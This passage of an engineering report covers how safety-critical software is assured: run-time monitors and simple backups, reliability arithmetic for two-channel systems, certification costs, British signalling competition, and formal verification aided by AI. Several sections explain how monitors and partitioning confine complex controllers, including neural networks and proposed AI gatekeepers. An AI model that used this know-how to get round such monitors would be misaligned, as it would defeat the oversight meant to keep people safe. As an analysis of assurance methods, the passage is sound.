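The routers and cables between the two ends can therefore stay in the commodity tier. Their failures can stop trains but should not cause a collision, as long as the checks work and the keys stay secret. A 32-bit code, for example, would miss only about one in 4.3 billion random changes. But this approach depends on the train being able to stop. An aircraft's flight controls could detect a missing message just as reliably, but they would still need a command to follow because the aircraft cannot stop in flight.

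### What a pilot's tablet may do

Software that gives information to a pilot can have serious effects even if it has no connection to the controls. European and American rules for electronic flight bags therefore classify applications by what would happen if they failed. Type A applications have no effect on safety if they fail. The failure of a type B application, such as one that displays charts or calculates take-off speeds, must be no more than a minor hazard. The airline has to train its pilots to use the electronic flight bag and give them a procedure for when it fails.

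The tablet may show the aircraft's position on a chart, but pilots must navigate by the certified instruments. These rules depend on pilots noticing a wrong answer, having another source to compare it with, and having time to do so. Pilots can easily notice a frozen screen but may miss a plausible wrong number.

In March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 barely took off from Melbourne. A pilot had entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into a laptop that calculated the take-off settings. The laptop correctly calculated the thrust and speeds for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. Four pilots were in the cockpit, and the airline's procedures included several checks, but nobody noticed the error in time. The tail struck the runway, and the aircraft got airborne only after the captain selected full thrust.

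An earlier error of this kind probably caused the crash of a Boeing 747 freighter on take-off from Halifax, Canada, in October 2004, which killed all seven people on board. Investigators concluded that the crew had probably used a laptop to calculate the take-off settings from the previous flight's weight.

The software worked as designed in both cases, so certifying the laptop to a higher level would not have corrected the weight. But the accidents cast doubt on whether a wrong take-off calculation is only a minor hazard. Calling it minor assumes that the pilots will catch the error, and Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it classified the hazard from MCAS. When people routinely follow a device's advice, limiting it to advice provides much less protection than a physical barrier.

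### Switching to a simple backup

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for control software that is too complex to verify. Simplex pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple backup that only has to keep the machine safe, and a monitor switches control between them. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle, because its new flight-control software had a secondary controller based on the older 747.

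Engineers call the general method run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes a complex function and the trusted parts around it: an input checker, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The trusted parts need the level of assurance required for the hazard, while the complex function can have less. Proposals for AI "gatekeepers" follow the same pattern.

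The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. It should let the complex controller continue only if the backup could recover from every state that the machine might reach before the next check. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary, and its backup controller simply brakes. The complex controller may continue as long as

d > e + (vT + ½uT²) + (v + uT)² / 2b

where d is the measured distance to the boundary, e is the largest possible error in that measurement, and v is the drone's speed towards the boundary. T is the time between checks, u is the greatest acceleration that the complex controller can command, and b is the backup's braking deceleration. The first bracket is how far the drone could travel before the next check, and the last term is how far it would then need to stop.

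If the drone is flying at 10 metres per second, with e = 2 metres, T = 0.1 seconds, and u = 5 and b = 4 metres per second squared, it could travel 1.0 metre before the next check and reach 10.5 metres per second. It would then need 13.8 metres to stop. Adding the measurement error gives a total of 16.8 metres, so the monitor switches to the backup when the measured distance falls to that value.

If the monitor checked only once a second, the drone could travel 12.5 metres and reach 15 metres per second between checks, so the switching distance would grow to 42.6 metres. A slow monitor can be as safe as a fast one, but it keeps the drone out of much more of the permitted area.

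The calculation does not depend on how the complex controller works. The controller could be a neural network or contain serious bugs, as long as it cannot exceed the assumed acceleration or interfere with the trusted parts. Run-time assurance therefore needs partitioning or separate computers as well.

### How much a monitor improves reliability

Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands may fail together more often than once in a million, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases even when separate teams write the programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that multiplying probabilities can be valid if one system is simple enough to be possibly perfect, meaning it may never fail dangerously.

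Their starting point was the Sizewell B reactor. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and its required failure rate was no worse than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was so simple that it might have had no design faults at all. Either could shut down the reactor. Their argument, which extends the possible-perfection formula that Rushby applied to aircraft software, has four steps:

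1. The reactor stays unprotected only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. The simple system can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that if it is imperfect, it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a permanent property of the simple system. If the complex system fails on a particular demand, that does not make the simple one any more likely to be imperfect.
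4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most P(complex system fails) × P(simple system is imperfect).

If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, multiplying these probabilities gives 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7, or one failure in 10 million demands.

The third step works if the two probabilities are known, but assessors have to estimate them. If the complex system fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessors may also lose confidence in the simple system. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that an assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities will not be independent.

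Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding an allowance for causes that could defeat both systems. They suggest 10^-5, also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. The total in the example becomes 10^-5 + 10^-7, or about one failure in 99,000 demands. That is still 99 times better than the complex system alone, but about 100 times worse than the product alone. Reducing the probability that the simple system is imperfect to one in 100,000 would barely change the total.

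An alternative is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident in the one-in-1,000 figure and 90% confident in the one-in-10,000 figure, they can be at least 85% confident that the combined system fails less than once in 10 million demands. This avoids the allowance but leaves a doubt of up to 15%, and the result gives no further information about it.

An aircraft monitor works continuously instead of waiting for a demand, so the corresponding formula uses rates:

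Rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

F is the failure rate of the main system, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything they share, such as a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby think good design can make M very small, because the monitor does a different job from the main system. If F is 10^-5 per hour and P is 10^-4, F × P is 10^-9 per hour, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. A shared sensor that gave dangerous readings once in a million hours would make the total about 1,000 times higher.

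Aviation guidelines suggest that a level C main system with a level A monitor can perform a level A function. This could save a lot of work, because the complex main system needs less evidence and only the small monitor has to meet the strictest requirements. But level C software still has to meet 62 objectives, so the guidelines support using less thoroughly verified software under a monitor without giving comparable support to software from the commodity tier.

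### False alarms and wrong rules

A monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, as Rushby puts it. Other equipment ignores the faulty system's output, and something else has to take over. If the alarm was false, the monitor has disabled a working system.

A monitor that checks very often can raise many false alarms even if its error rate is tiny. Suppose it checks ten times a second and each check has a one in 100 million chance of a false alarm. It will raise one about every 2,800 hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have 1,080 false alarms a year. If the main system fails once in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have only 30 real failures a year, so 97% of the alarms would be false.

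The assurance needed against false alarms depends on what an alarm does. Littlewood and Rushby consider modest assurance sufficient if the alarm gives pilots a warning they can investigate. They would require much more if it automatically shuts something down at a critical moment.

A monitor can make an emergency worse if its designers made a wrong assumption, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903. On 12 May 1997, the Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly, and its pilots struggled to recover. A monitor was checking whether the data from an electronic connection was plausible, and its designers had assumed that an aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees a second. When the stalled aircraft rolled faster than that, the monitor treated the data as a sign of a failed connection and triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays.

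The monitor had applied its rule correctly, so formally verifying its code would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution in this case, because implausible data did not reliably indicate a broken connection and a mistaken reset was dangerous.

Trying to prevent false alarms can also block real ones. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Investigators recommended that the device should always be able to trigger a warning.

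Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor would have detected an uneven distribution much earlier in the flight and would probably raise few false alarms. More generally, they recommend taking a monitor's rules from the aircraft's safety case rather than from the software's detailed requirements. A monitor that checked the software against those requirements would miss errors in the requirements themselves, which are the most likely problems.

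### Hazards that a monitor cannot control

A correct rule helps only if the backup is safe. A drone might land immediately when its main controller appears unreliable, which is sensible over a field but not over a motorway. An airliner's backup must be able to fly and land the aircraft, so it cannot be nearly as simple as a train's emergency brake. The more the backup has to do, the harder it is to argue that it may be perfect.

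The monitor must also be able to measure the hazard. It can calculate a drone's distance from a boundary, but it cannot easily detect when a train's camera system has missed a person on the track. To do that, it would need its own way to recognise people, which could be as hard to verify as the original system. The same problem arises whenever the complex software's main task is to interpret its surroundings.

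Some hazards, such as the uncommanded elevator movements that EASA warned of on the A320, develop too quickly for a backup to correct. A monitor that responded only once the nose dropped might be too late to prevent structural damage. The monitor would have to check each command before the elevators moved, using a rule that distinguished a dangerous movement from the sharp one a pilot might need to avoid a collision.

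## What certification costs and how it shapes the market

Level A flight software probably costs several times as much per line as level D software. Nobody has measured the difference well, because companies seldom publish their costs and almost never build the same program both with and without certification.

### The cost of a line of code

The most detailed figures come from a study for Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation. The study estimated how many lines of code a developer completes in a day at each level. The costs below assume a developer costs $1,000 a day.

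| Level | Lines per day | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | $83–333 |
| B | 8–20 | $50–125 |
| C | 15–40 | $25–67 |
| D | 25–64 | $16–40 |

Level A software costs about five times as much as level D if both teams are fast, and eight times as much if both are slow. The ranges overlap, so a fast level A team can cost less than a slow level B one. They come from industry experience under the older DO-178B, and other cost models in the same study are less pessimistic. The table does not show the gap between certified and uncertified software, because level D software still has to meet a standard.

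One Brazilian company recorded its hours on a level A flight-control program it developed from 2013 to 2017. The project took 270,560 hours and produced about 170,000 lines of code, or five lines per eight-hour day. At $1,000 a day, that is about $200 a line, near the middle of the Eurocontrol range. But tools generated some of the code, and the total may leave out the hours of an American supplier that wrote the low-level software.

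The same project also suggests a smaller gap. Its engineers had estimated the work with COCOMO II, a widely used formula that starts from a program's size and adjusts for its difficulty. The formula added 26% for very high reliability and 23% for heavy documentation, or 55% combined. The project then took 42% more work than predicted, partly because the program grew beyond the planned 140,000 lines. Even if certification had caused the whole overrun, level A would cost only about 2.2 times as much as a similar program with average reliability and documentation.

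The cost comparison also depends on how carefully the uncertified software was made. A well-run team can write up to about 16 lines a day of embedded software that is business-critical but not safety-critical. Level A work, at 12 lines a day, costs only a third more per line. Consultants' figures of 20 to 40% overhead make sense against that baseline, but not against software that a company writes quickly and fixes after release.

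Some published cost figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Avionics' article *DO-178C* reports a cost of about $100 a line "in some cases", a figure from Real-Time Innovations. The figure is plausible for level A, but the company sells ready-made software with certification evidence, and the figure helps it persuade customers not to write their own.

### Why the price per copy explains little

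Suppose certification adds $75 to the cost of each line of code. A program of 100,000 lines then costs an extra $7.5 million. That adds $7,500 per copy if the program is installed in 1,000 aircraft, but only 7.5 cents per copy for a program of the same size installed in 100 million phones.

The phone maker could easily afford 7.5 cents per copy, so that cost cannot explain why commodity software goes uncertified. Certification costs the least per copy in the largest markets and is a heavier burden for a company that sells a few hundred specialised devices.

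Size and frequent changes are a better explanation. Suppose the phone's operating system has 10 million lines and its maker releases a new version every month. Initial certification would cost $750 million, or $7.50 a phone. Suppose also that checking the system again costs $20 a line, much less than certifying it the first time:

- Each release would cost $200 million to check, or $2.4 billion a year. That is $24 a year for each phone.
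- At $1,000 a day, each release would need 200,000 days of work. About 10,000 people would have to work on nothing else to finish within the month.
- A fix for a security flaw would have to wait for them, while attackers could exploit the flaw.

If the aircraft program changes once every two years, rechecking all of it costs an average of $1 million a year. The manufacturer can do this with about four people, and airlines do not expect new features every month.

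The phone maker would not need to check everything if it could show that a change affected only part of the system. If that part were 5% of the code, the annual cost would fall to $120 million, and 500 people could do the work. Rebecca Morrison, a programme director at RTCA, told Avionics that testing all the software again is one of the largest costs in aviation too. She considers it essential to show that developers can change one piece independently of the rest. Partitioning helps aircraft manufacturers show this, but a phone maker would have to design its system around similar barriers to make the same saving.

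The maker of a popular AI service could likewise afford one thorough assessment, but the assessment would be out of date by the next release.

### Cheaper instruments for small aircraft

Small aircraft provide the closest thing to a natural experiment on the cost of certification. Americans can fly amateur-built aircraft, which the FAA classes as "experimental", in the same airspace as factory-built ones. For decades, companies could sell uncertified instruments for experimental aircraft, while the owner of a factory-built Cessna had to buy certified ones.

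Certified displays cost much more than experimental ones. *Cheaper, safer, better*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), puts certified electronic displays for older aircraft at $10,000 to $20,000 plus installation. The experimental version of Garmin's G5, a small display that shows the aircraft's speed, altitude and whether it is level, cost less than $2,000. AOPA's *Experimental avionics show the way* puts Dynon's larger SkyView system at about $10,000, less than half the price of comparable certified equipment.

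Bill Stone, a manager at Garmin, told AOPA that a product that cost a couple of million dollars to develop under ASTM's standards might cost $8 million to $10 million under the full procedure for aircraft below 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes). Covering all small aircraft could cost $20 million. Stone said the unit would perform no differently.

An extra $6 million to $8 million would add $600 to $800 to the cost of each unit if Garmin sold 10,000, and $6,000 to $8,000 if it sold only 1,000. The higher figure is several times the price of the experimental version. In a market this small, certification can determine whether a cheap product exists.

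The FAA began to ease approval in 2014, when it simplified the rules for angle-of-attack indicators, which warn pilots that the wing is close to stalling. According to the FAA's *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction*, the agency extended the approach to other equipment because this change succeeded. In July 2016 it issued a policy on "non-required safety enhancing equipment" (NORSEE), which covers devices such as traffic advisory systems, terrain warnings and autopilots.

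In April 2016 the FAA also approved Dynon's D-10A as a replacement for the main attitude indicator in some Cessna and Piper aircraft. Pilots flying in cloud use this instrument to tell which way is up, so the FAA was approving more than optional extras. The D-10A was already 14 years old and common in experimental aircraft.

Garmin's G5 then became available for factory-built aircraft too. Stone said that Garmin designed it to an ASTM standard and tested the finished device against the specification, without the detailed examination of its software that DO-178 requires. The FAA accepted this because the device is simple and a small aircraft puts fewer people at risk than an airliner. Manufacturers still had to show the FAA that they could build every unit to the same quality.

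The approved G5 cost just over $2,000. TruTrak and Trio, which had made autopilots only for experimental aircraft, also entered the larger market. Dynon's products were in about 15,000 of the 35,000 experimental and light sport aircraft in the United States. The change opened a market of about 140,000 other piston-engined aircraft to the company.

The G5's two prices show that the easier approval route added little to the cost, but not what full certification would have added, because Garmin did not put the G5 through it. The displays at $10,000 to $20,000 were older designs that combined more functions, so certification explains only part of the price difference. Garmin and AOPA had both campaigned for easier approval.

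The evidence on safety is much weaker than the evidence on price. The FAA asserts that such equipment can bring "substantial safety benefits, often with minimal risk", but neither the FAA nor AOPA gives accident figures. There is good reason to expect a benefit, because the new displays replaced mechanical gyroscopes driven by vacuum pumps, which fail often enough that pilots practise flying without them. An owner who cannot afford a certified replacement may keep the old instrument.

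Dave Hirschman, a writer for AOPA, describes practising approaches with a 15-year-old certified satellite navigation unit. After a sharp turn, the unit was slow to redraw the course and pointed about 20 degrees off, while an uncertified portable unit tracked the aircraft accurately. This mainly shows that new equipment can beat old equipment. A proper test would compare accident rates in aircraft with and without the new instruments, and allow for the possibility that more careful owners buy them.

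The case gives fairly good evidence that full certification kept cheap instruments out of small aircraft, but we still don't know whether admitting them saved lives. The case gives little support for relaxing the rules on complicated software, because the FAA relied on the devices being simple enough to test from the outside.

### How two companies came to dominate British signalling

Certification can also reduce the number of suppliers, since each must recover the cost of certification from its sales. Britain's main-line signalling market, which is in the critical tier, has very few suppliers, although certification is only one of the causes.

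Network Rail, the public body that owns the main-line tracks, spends £800 million to £900 million a year on signalling. ORR's *Signalling market study* (2021) found that Siemens and Alstom's combined share of Network Rail's spending on major projects had risen from about 70% in the 2000s to a projected share of about 90% for 2019–2024. The two companies or their predecessors had made 97 or 98% of the electronic interlockings in use.

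Siemens and Alstom's position goes back to British Rail, which developed a standard electronic interlocking in the mid-1980s. When the government privatised the railway, two companies received the rights to it, which later passed to Siemens and Alstom through takeovers. For years Atkins, an engineering company, competed with them by installing their interlockings under licence. But companies without their own interlocking gradually stopped bidding for major work. They led 25 of the 56 bids for the main contracts in 2012, and only one of 21 in 2020.

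Costs rose over the same period. Network Rail measures projects in units based mainly on the number of signals and points. Adjusted for inflation, the cost per unit rose by 77%, from £232,000 in the five years to 2014 to £412,000 in the five years to 2019. ORR notes that larger projects and new technology may explain some of the increase.

Prices tended to be lower where companies competed. Projects that Network Rail awarded directly averaged 31% over budget, while those it put out to tender averaged 4% under. For one common type of work, the average cost per unit was £300,000 for direct awards and £226,000 for tenders, or 25% less. But the gap shrinks to 3% without the projects that Network Rail considered outliers. These figures suggest, but do not prove, that competition lowered prices, and they cannot show how much of the 77% increase was due to a lack of competition.

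### What kept competitors out

The ORR study identified several barriers, most of which have little to do with proving that a product is safe.

| Barrier | Evidence | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the standard interlocking | Siemens and Alstom hold the rights | Privatisation and takeovers |
| British signalling rules | Adapting an interlocking costs £15–20 million and typically takes 3–5 years | National rules and approval |
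| Product acceptance | A supplier needs a sponsor, usually a regional manager, for a trial | Approval procedure and managers' incentives |
| Connections to existing equipment | Rivals' private designs make connections costly | Suppliers' commercial interests |
| Uncertain demand | 55% of the work planned from 2006 to 2021 never reached the market | Public funding |
| Preference for familiar products | Some tenders specified Siemens' or Alstom's products | Maintenance and procurement |

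Network Rail told ORR that it had tried to introduce two interlockings from other European countries. Both "easily met the safety requirements", but their makers had to redesign the core software to follow British signalling principles, which are Britain's own rules for how a safe railway should operate. Suppliers that had already paid to satisfy another country's rules therefore had to pay again.

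The cost of adaptation matters because sales are uncertain. A company with a profit margin of 10% needs £200 million of work to recover £20 million spent on adaptation. Network Rail could not promise a supplier that much work, because it cannot borrow or move money between its five-year budgets. If costs rise, it postpones projects. In the American nuclear market, low demand drove suppliers out even though the plants still needed qualified equipment.

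Regional managers also had good reasons to avoid unfamiliar products. A new interlocking requires extra training and spare parts, and a signalling engineer can stay qualified to maintain only a limited number of products. If a trial goes badly, the manager's own region suffers the delays, while the whole network shares the benefits of competition.

Approval can favour an existing supplier even when no rule requires the customer to keep it. Network Rail's *ETCS System Safety Assurance* (2026) justifies giving Synergy Rail a contract worth about £420,000 without a competition, for work on signalling changes between Heathrow and Ealing Broadway in west London. Synergy Rail had worked on the project since 2015 and knew its safety case, and Network Rail expected a replacement to cost more and cause delays. Synergy Rail is a consultancy, so this is only indirect evidence about signalling manufacturers.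 But a manufacturer that has written a safety case has a similar advantage when the customer wants changes.

Certification helped make entry expensive, but inherited rights and unreliable orders explain much of why so few companies took the risk. A regulator that created a market for verified AI could avoid some of these problems by accepting approvals from other countries and requiring open interfaces. It would be harder to guarantee enough orders for several competing suppliers to recover their investment.

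### Two mergers

Suppliers are so few that competition authorities have had to step in when some tried to merge. On 6 February 2019 the European Commission blocked Siemens' purchase of Alstom. Agence Europe's *Commission derails Siemens’ proposed acquisition of Alstom* quotes the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, as saying that in some signalling markets "there would be no competition left". The Commission had approved more than 3,000 mergers in ten years and blocked only seven, according to *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on the proposed acquisition of Alstom by Siemens* (Vestager, 2019).

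The law firm Beale & Co reports that ORR expected the merged company to control about 75% of British signalling, and an even larger share of interlockings. ORR thought the loss of competition could cost tens of millions of pounds a year. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, also worried about interlockings and automatic train protection.

In August 2021 Hitachi agreed to buy the signalling business of the French company Thales for €1.66 billion. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the effect on digital signalling, which sends instructions to a screen in the driver's cab and can replace signals beside the track. According to its report, *Anticipated acquisition by Hitachi Rail, Ltd of Thales SA’s Ground Transportation Systems* (2023), the four largest suppliers, including Hitachi and Thales, had between 90 and 100% of this market on Europe's main lines. No other company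 had delivered a digital project worth more than £100 million in Europe.

The CMA found that adapting a system to a new country and getting it approved there took significant time and investment. It did not expect smaller companies to replace the competition that the merger would remove. It therefore allowed the merger only if Hitachi sold its main-line signalling business in France, Germany and the UK. The CMA's *Hitachi / Thales merger inquiry* records that Hitachi completed the sale to the Italian company Mer Mec on 31 July 2024.

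The CMA did not object to the merger's effect on metro signalling, although metros also use safety-critical software. The need for certification alone does not determine how many competitors a market has.

### What Britain's remedies had achieved by 2026

ORR could have referred the signalling market to the CMA for a full investigation. In 2021 it instead recommended changes to Network Rail, including neutral tenders, open interfaces, more cooperation between suppliers and greater certainty about future work.

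Network Rail responded with a new ten-year framework of agreements with chosen suppliers. It offered to pay part of the cost of developing digital products, which reduced one of the barriers. It also required digital suppliers to follow the European Train Control System (ETCS), a common standard for signalling in the cab. In its *Signalling Market Study Remedies monitoring report* (2023), the regulator, ORR, was satisfied with most of the changes but left two recommendations open, on workplace culture and on measuring performance. It called unit costs the "ultimate test" and said a trend would be visible only after several projects were complete.

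In April 2024, Network Rail announced the winners of the framework, which it valued at £4 billion, including £3 billion for digital signalling (Network Rail, 2024). The digital contracts went to Siemens, Alstom, and two partnerships, one between AtkinsRéalis and the Spanish company CAF and the other between Thales and VolkerRail. Network Rail counted two of the suppliers as new to the British market. BidStats' *Train Control Systems Framework* shows that Hitachi took Thales's place after the merger.

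Demand then fell short again. Network Rail's *Our delivery plan for Digital Signalling* (2026) compares its plans from March 2024 and March 2026 for the five years to March 2029:

| Planned spending | March 2024 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signalling renewals | £545 million | £257 million | −53% |
| Equipment for trains | £812 million | £535 million | −34% |
| All digital signalling work | £1,544 million | £994 million | −36% |

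The largest cut was in north-west and central England, where planned spending on digital renewals fell from £305 million to £10 million. Network Rail moved some work to later years because of pressure on its budget, delays in fitting equipment to trains and changes to its plans. It gave the suppliers early development work to soften the effect and acknowledged that a stable flow of projects was crucial to their confidence.

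The reforms had brought in new suppliers but had not made demand reliable. In early 2026, ORR was still monitoring whether its remedies were helping companies enter the market and reducing costs. All four digital suppliers were still developing their products, and Network Rail expected them to finish by March 2029.

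## Why proof methods rarely spread to ordinary software

Few buyers of ordinary software would pay for a full proof of a large program that changed every month and had no precise specification. Certification rules were probably not the obstacle, since any company was free to use proof, and some did when a tool ran automatically, finished in minutes and looked for simple errors. Since 2025 AI has made proofs much cheaper to write, but it has helped less with specifications.

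### Six possible obstacles

Engineers long considered verification useful "only in very niche cases" at best, as Gavran recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026). There are several possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible obstacle | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Certification ties proof to regulated industries | Proof is common where a standard demands it and absent elsewhere |
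| Ordinary software changes too often | Companies adopt tools that can recheck a change in minutes |
| Nobody has written a specification | Proof spreads first to programs whose correct behaviour is easy to state |
| Developers don't pay for the harm their bugs do | Companies that suffer from their own bugs adopt proof first |
| Too few people can write proofs | Adoption jumps once machines can write them |
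| Proof tools don't fit ordinary languages and code | Adoption jumps once the tools work on existing programs |

Aviation and railway standards accept proof but don't require it, and RATP chose it for line 14 after a difficult earlier project. A certification requirement therefore does little to explain why proof is used in these industries but rarely in ordinary software. Certification does, however, lead developers of safety-critical software to spend heavily on evidence. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) suggests that they could redirect some of that effort to proof, whereas companies that make uncertified software have no such spending to redirect.

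### A security kernel that never reached the market

In the 1980s, the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation developed a security kernel for its VAX computers. This virtualisation software would let users with secret data share a machine with users who were not allowed to see it. Digital was aiming for A1, the highest security rating from the US government's National Computer Security Center.

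The VAX security kernel kept the standard interfaces of Digital's two operating systems, so customers could go on using their existing applications (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*). Digital nevertheless cancelled the product before selling it. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) includes the reasons for the cancellation among the project's main lessons.

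Two of the obstacles in the table are unlikely to explain this outcome, because Digital had the experts and had designed the kernel to work with ordinary software. High costs, late delivery and weak demand are more plausible explanations, but the cancellation alone cannot show which mattered most. It does illustrate the difference between a rating and a mandate. Customers could have used an A1 rating to judge how secure the kernel was, but they would not have had to buy it, whereas airlines have to use certified flight controls.

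### What it costs to prove a kernel or a compiler

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that needs full control of the computer. Researchers at the Australian laboratory NICTA, later called Data61, built one called seL4 and proved that its code does what its specification says for every input. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA, is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code. Fisher and colleagues compare these and other verified systems:

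| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 | 227 cycles to send a message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 including proof | – | 3 | Compiled programs run 12% slower than with the ordinary GCC compiler at its second optimisation level |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
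| SHA-256 and HMAC (cryptography) | 407 | 14,400 | – | Same as an early OpenSSL version |

The loss of speed is modest except for CertiKOS, so slow programs were probably not the main obstacle. Labour was a more serious one. For seL4, design and programming took two person-years and the proof took 11. The team spent another nine on research and better proof tools, which later projects could reuse.

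At 220 working days a year and $1,000 a day, 13 person-years cost about $2.9 million, or $290 for each line of seL4. Including the research raises this to about $480. The Eurocontrol estimates for level A flight software ran from $83 to $333 a line, so a full proof cost roughly as much as expensive certification, or up to 50% more. This somewhat understates seL4's relative cost, because the 13 person-years did not include everything an aviation regulator would want. But a well-run team can write ordinary business-critical software for about $63 a line, and a company that would not pay for certification would have had little reason to pay for a proof.

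The CompCert compiler took much less work than the seL4 microkernel, although both are robust enough for practical use. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a compiler's task is easy to specify: the output must behave like the input. Nobody can describe the correct behaviour of a microkernel so briefly. CompCert also works in more than ten separate steps, which its developer could prove correct one at a time, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend closely on each other. The comparison supports the view that specifications are a major obstacle, but it doesn't isolate their effect.

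Both proofs rest on assumptions. In 2011, John Regehr reported that his team's random tests had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including a few in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that Leroy had not yet verified and in the description of the hardware. The team then used six years of processor time to look for cases where the verified part produced wrong code and found none, although every other compiler they tested had such bugs.

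CompCert could be especially useful in aviation, where developers seldom qualify their compilers. It accepts most of the C features the industry uses. Yet in 2017 engineers were still working to qualify it under DO-178. Certification created demand for trustworthy compilers, but it also slowed the adoption of new ones.

By that time companies had begun to adopt the seL4 kernel, while most other verified systems were research prototypes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, links to an announcement that seL4 now has a security proof for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones.

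### Helicopters that hackers could not take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether proof methods could protect whole vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) first tried the methods on a small open-source quadcopter, then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry up to two pilots.

A team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original quadcopter, with full access to its documents and source code. They connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

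The researchers then rewrote much of the software in a new language that rules out common memory errors. After 16 months they had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and most of the original functions. They proved that the quadcopter would reject any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and would eventually act on every valid message. The hackers had another six weeks and full access to the code, but could not break in remotely.

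The next version had two computers, one of which ran seL4 to separate the security-critical software from a camera program on ordinary Linux. DARPA gave the hackers complete control of the Linux side. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but could not leave their partition or disturb the flight. They also failed to break into the helicopter, whose safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

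This is strong evidence that a small proved kernel can confine unproved software. It is weaker evidence for the value of the other proofs, because the original quadcopter had almost no security. Even an unproved check on who sent each message would have stopped some attacks. The trials also excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware worked correctly.

DARPA hoped proof methods would spread through procurement. If military contracts required proofs, suppliers would acquire the skills and could then use them for insulin pumps and pacemakers. The follow-up studies that Fisher and colleagues describe were all with military programmes, on systems such as ground robots, networked weapons and satellites, and in 2017 the spread to civilian products was still only a hope.

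### What ordinary companies adopted

Facebook's static analysis tool, Infer, takes four hours to check all of the company's Android and iPhone code, but less than ten minutes to check one change. Developers have to deal with any problems it finds before they can add their change to the product. To run this fast, Infer looks for only a few kinds of error, such as using a null pointer. Nobody has to write a specification, because these would be errors in any program.

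Microsoft had a similar experience with Z3, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. According to Lean (2026), the project behind a popular language for writing programs and proofs, Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects. It was much less successful at proving whole programs correct, because a small code change could break the proof. The company, experts and tool were the same in both cases, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that frequent changes were an obstacle.

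Amazon's cloud engineers used model checking to look for errors in their designs. A rare combination of events that testers would probably never see can happen every second in a system as large as Amazon's. One engineer introduced the method to colleagues as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", avoiding the term "formal methods", and Fisher and colleagues think the neutral name helped. Model checking a design takes less work than proving the code, but it cannot show that the programmers followed the design.

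Amazon and Facebook run the software they write, so they bear much of the loss when it fails. Companies that sell software have traditionally not been liable for the damage its bugs do to customers. If weak liability held back proof methods, we would expect companies like Amazon and Facebook to adopt them early, as they did. But these two also had more money and more experts than most companies, which could also explain their early adoption. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a change in liability law.

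Full proofs did spread in cryptography. A function such as SHA-256 follows a public standard that rarely changes, and the program can be short enough to prove completely. One mistake can expose the data of millions of people. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that the Linux kernel contains verified cryptography, and OpenNET links to a report that the programming language Python uses some too.

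Products also move from the commodity tier into the critical one. For example, Siemens' interlockings run on ordinary servers, and Real-Time Innovations supplies ready-made aircraft software. Adding evidence or a safety layer to a product that already has a large market is often cheaper than finding a large market for one designed around proof.

### AI starts to write the proofs

In 2006 researchers estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. AI could make that shortage matter less. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argues that proofs suit language models unusually well because a small, reliable program can check them. If a model produces an invalid proof, the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

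At first, AI still needed human help with proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but needed an expert to act as its project manager.

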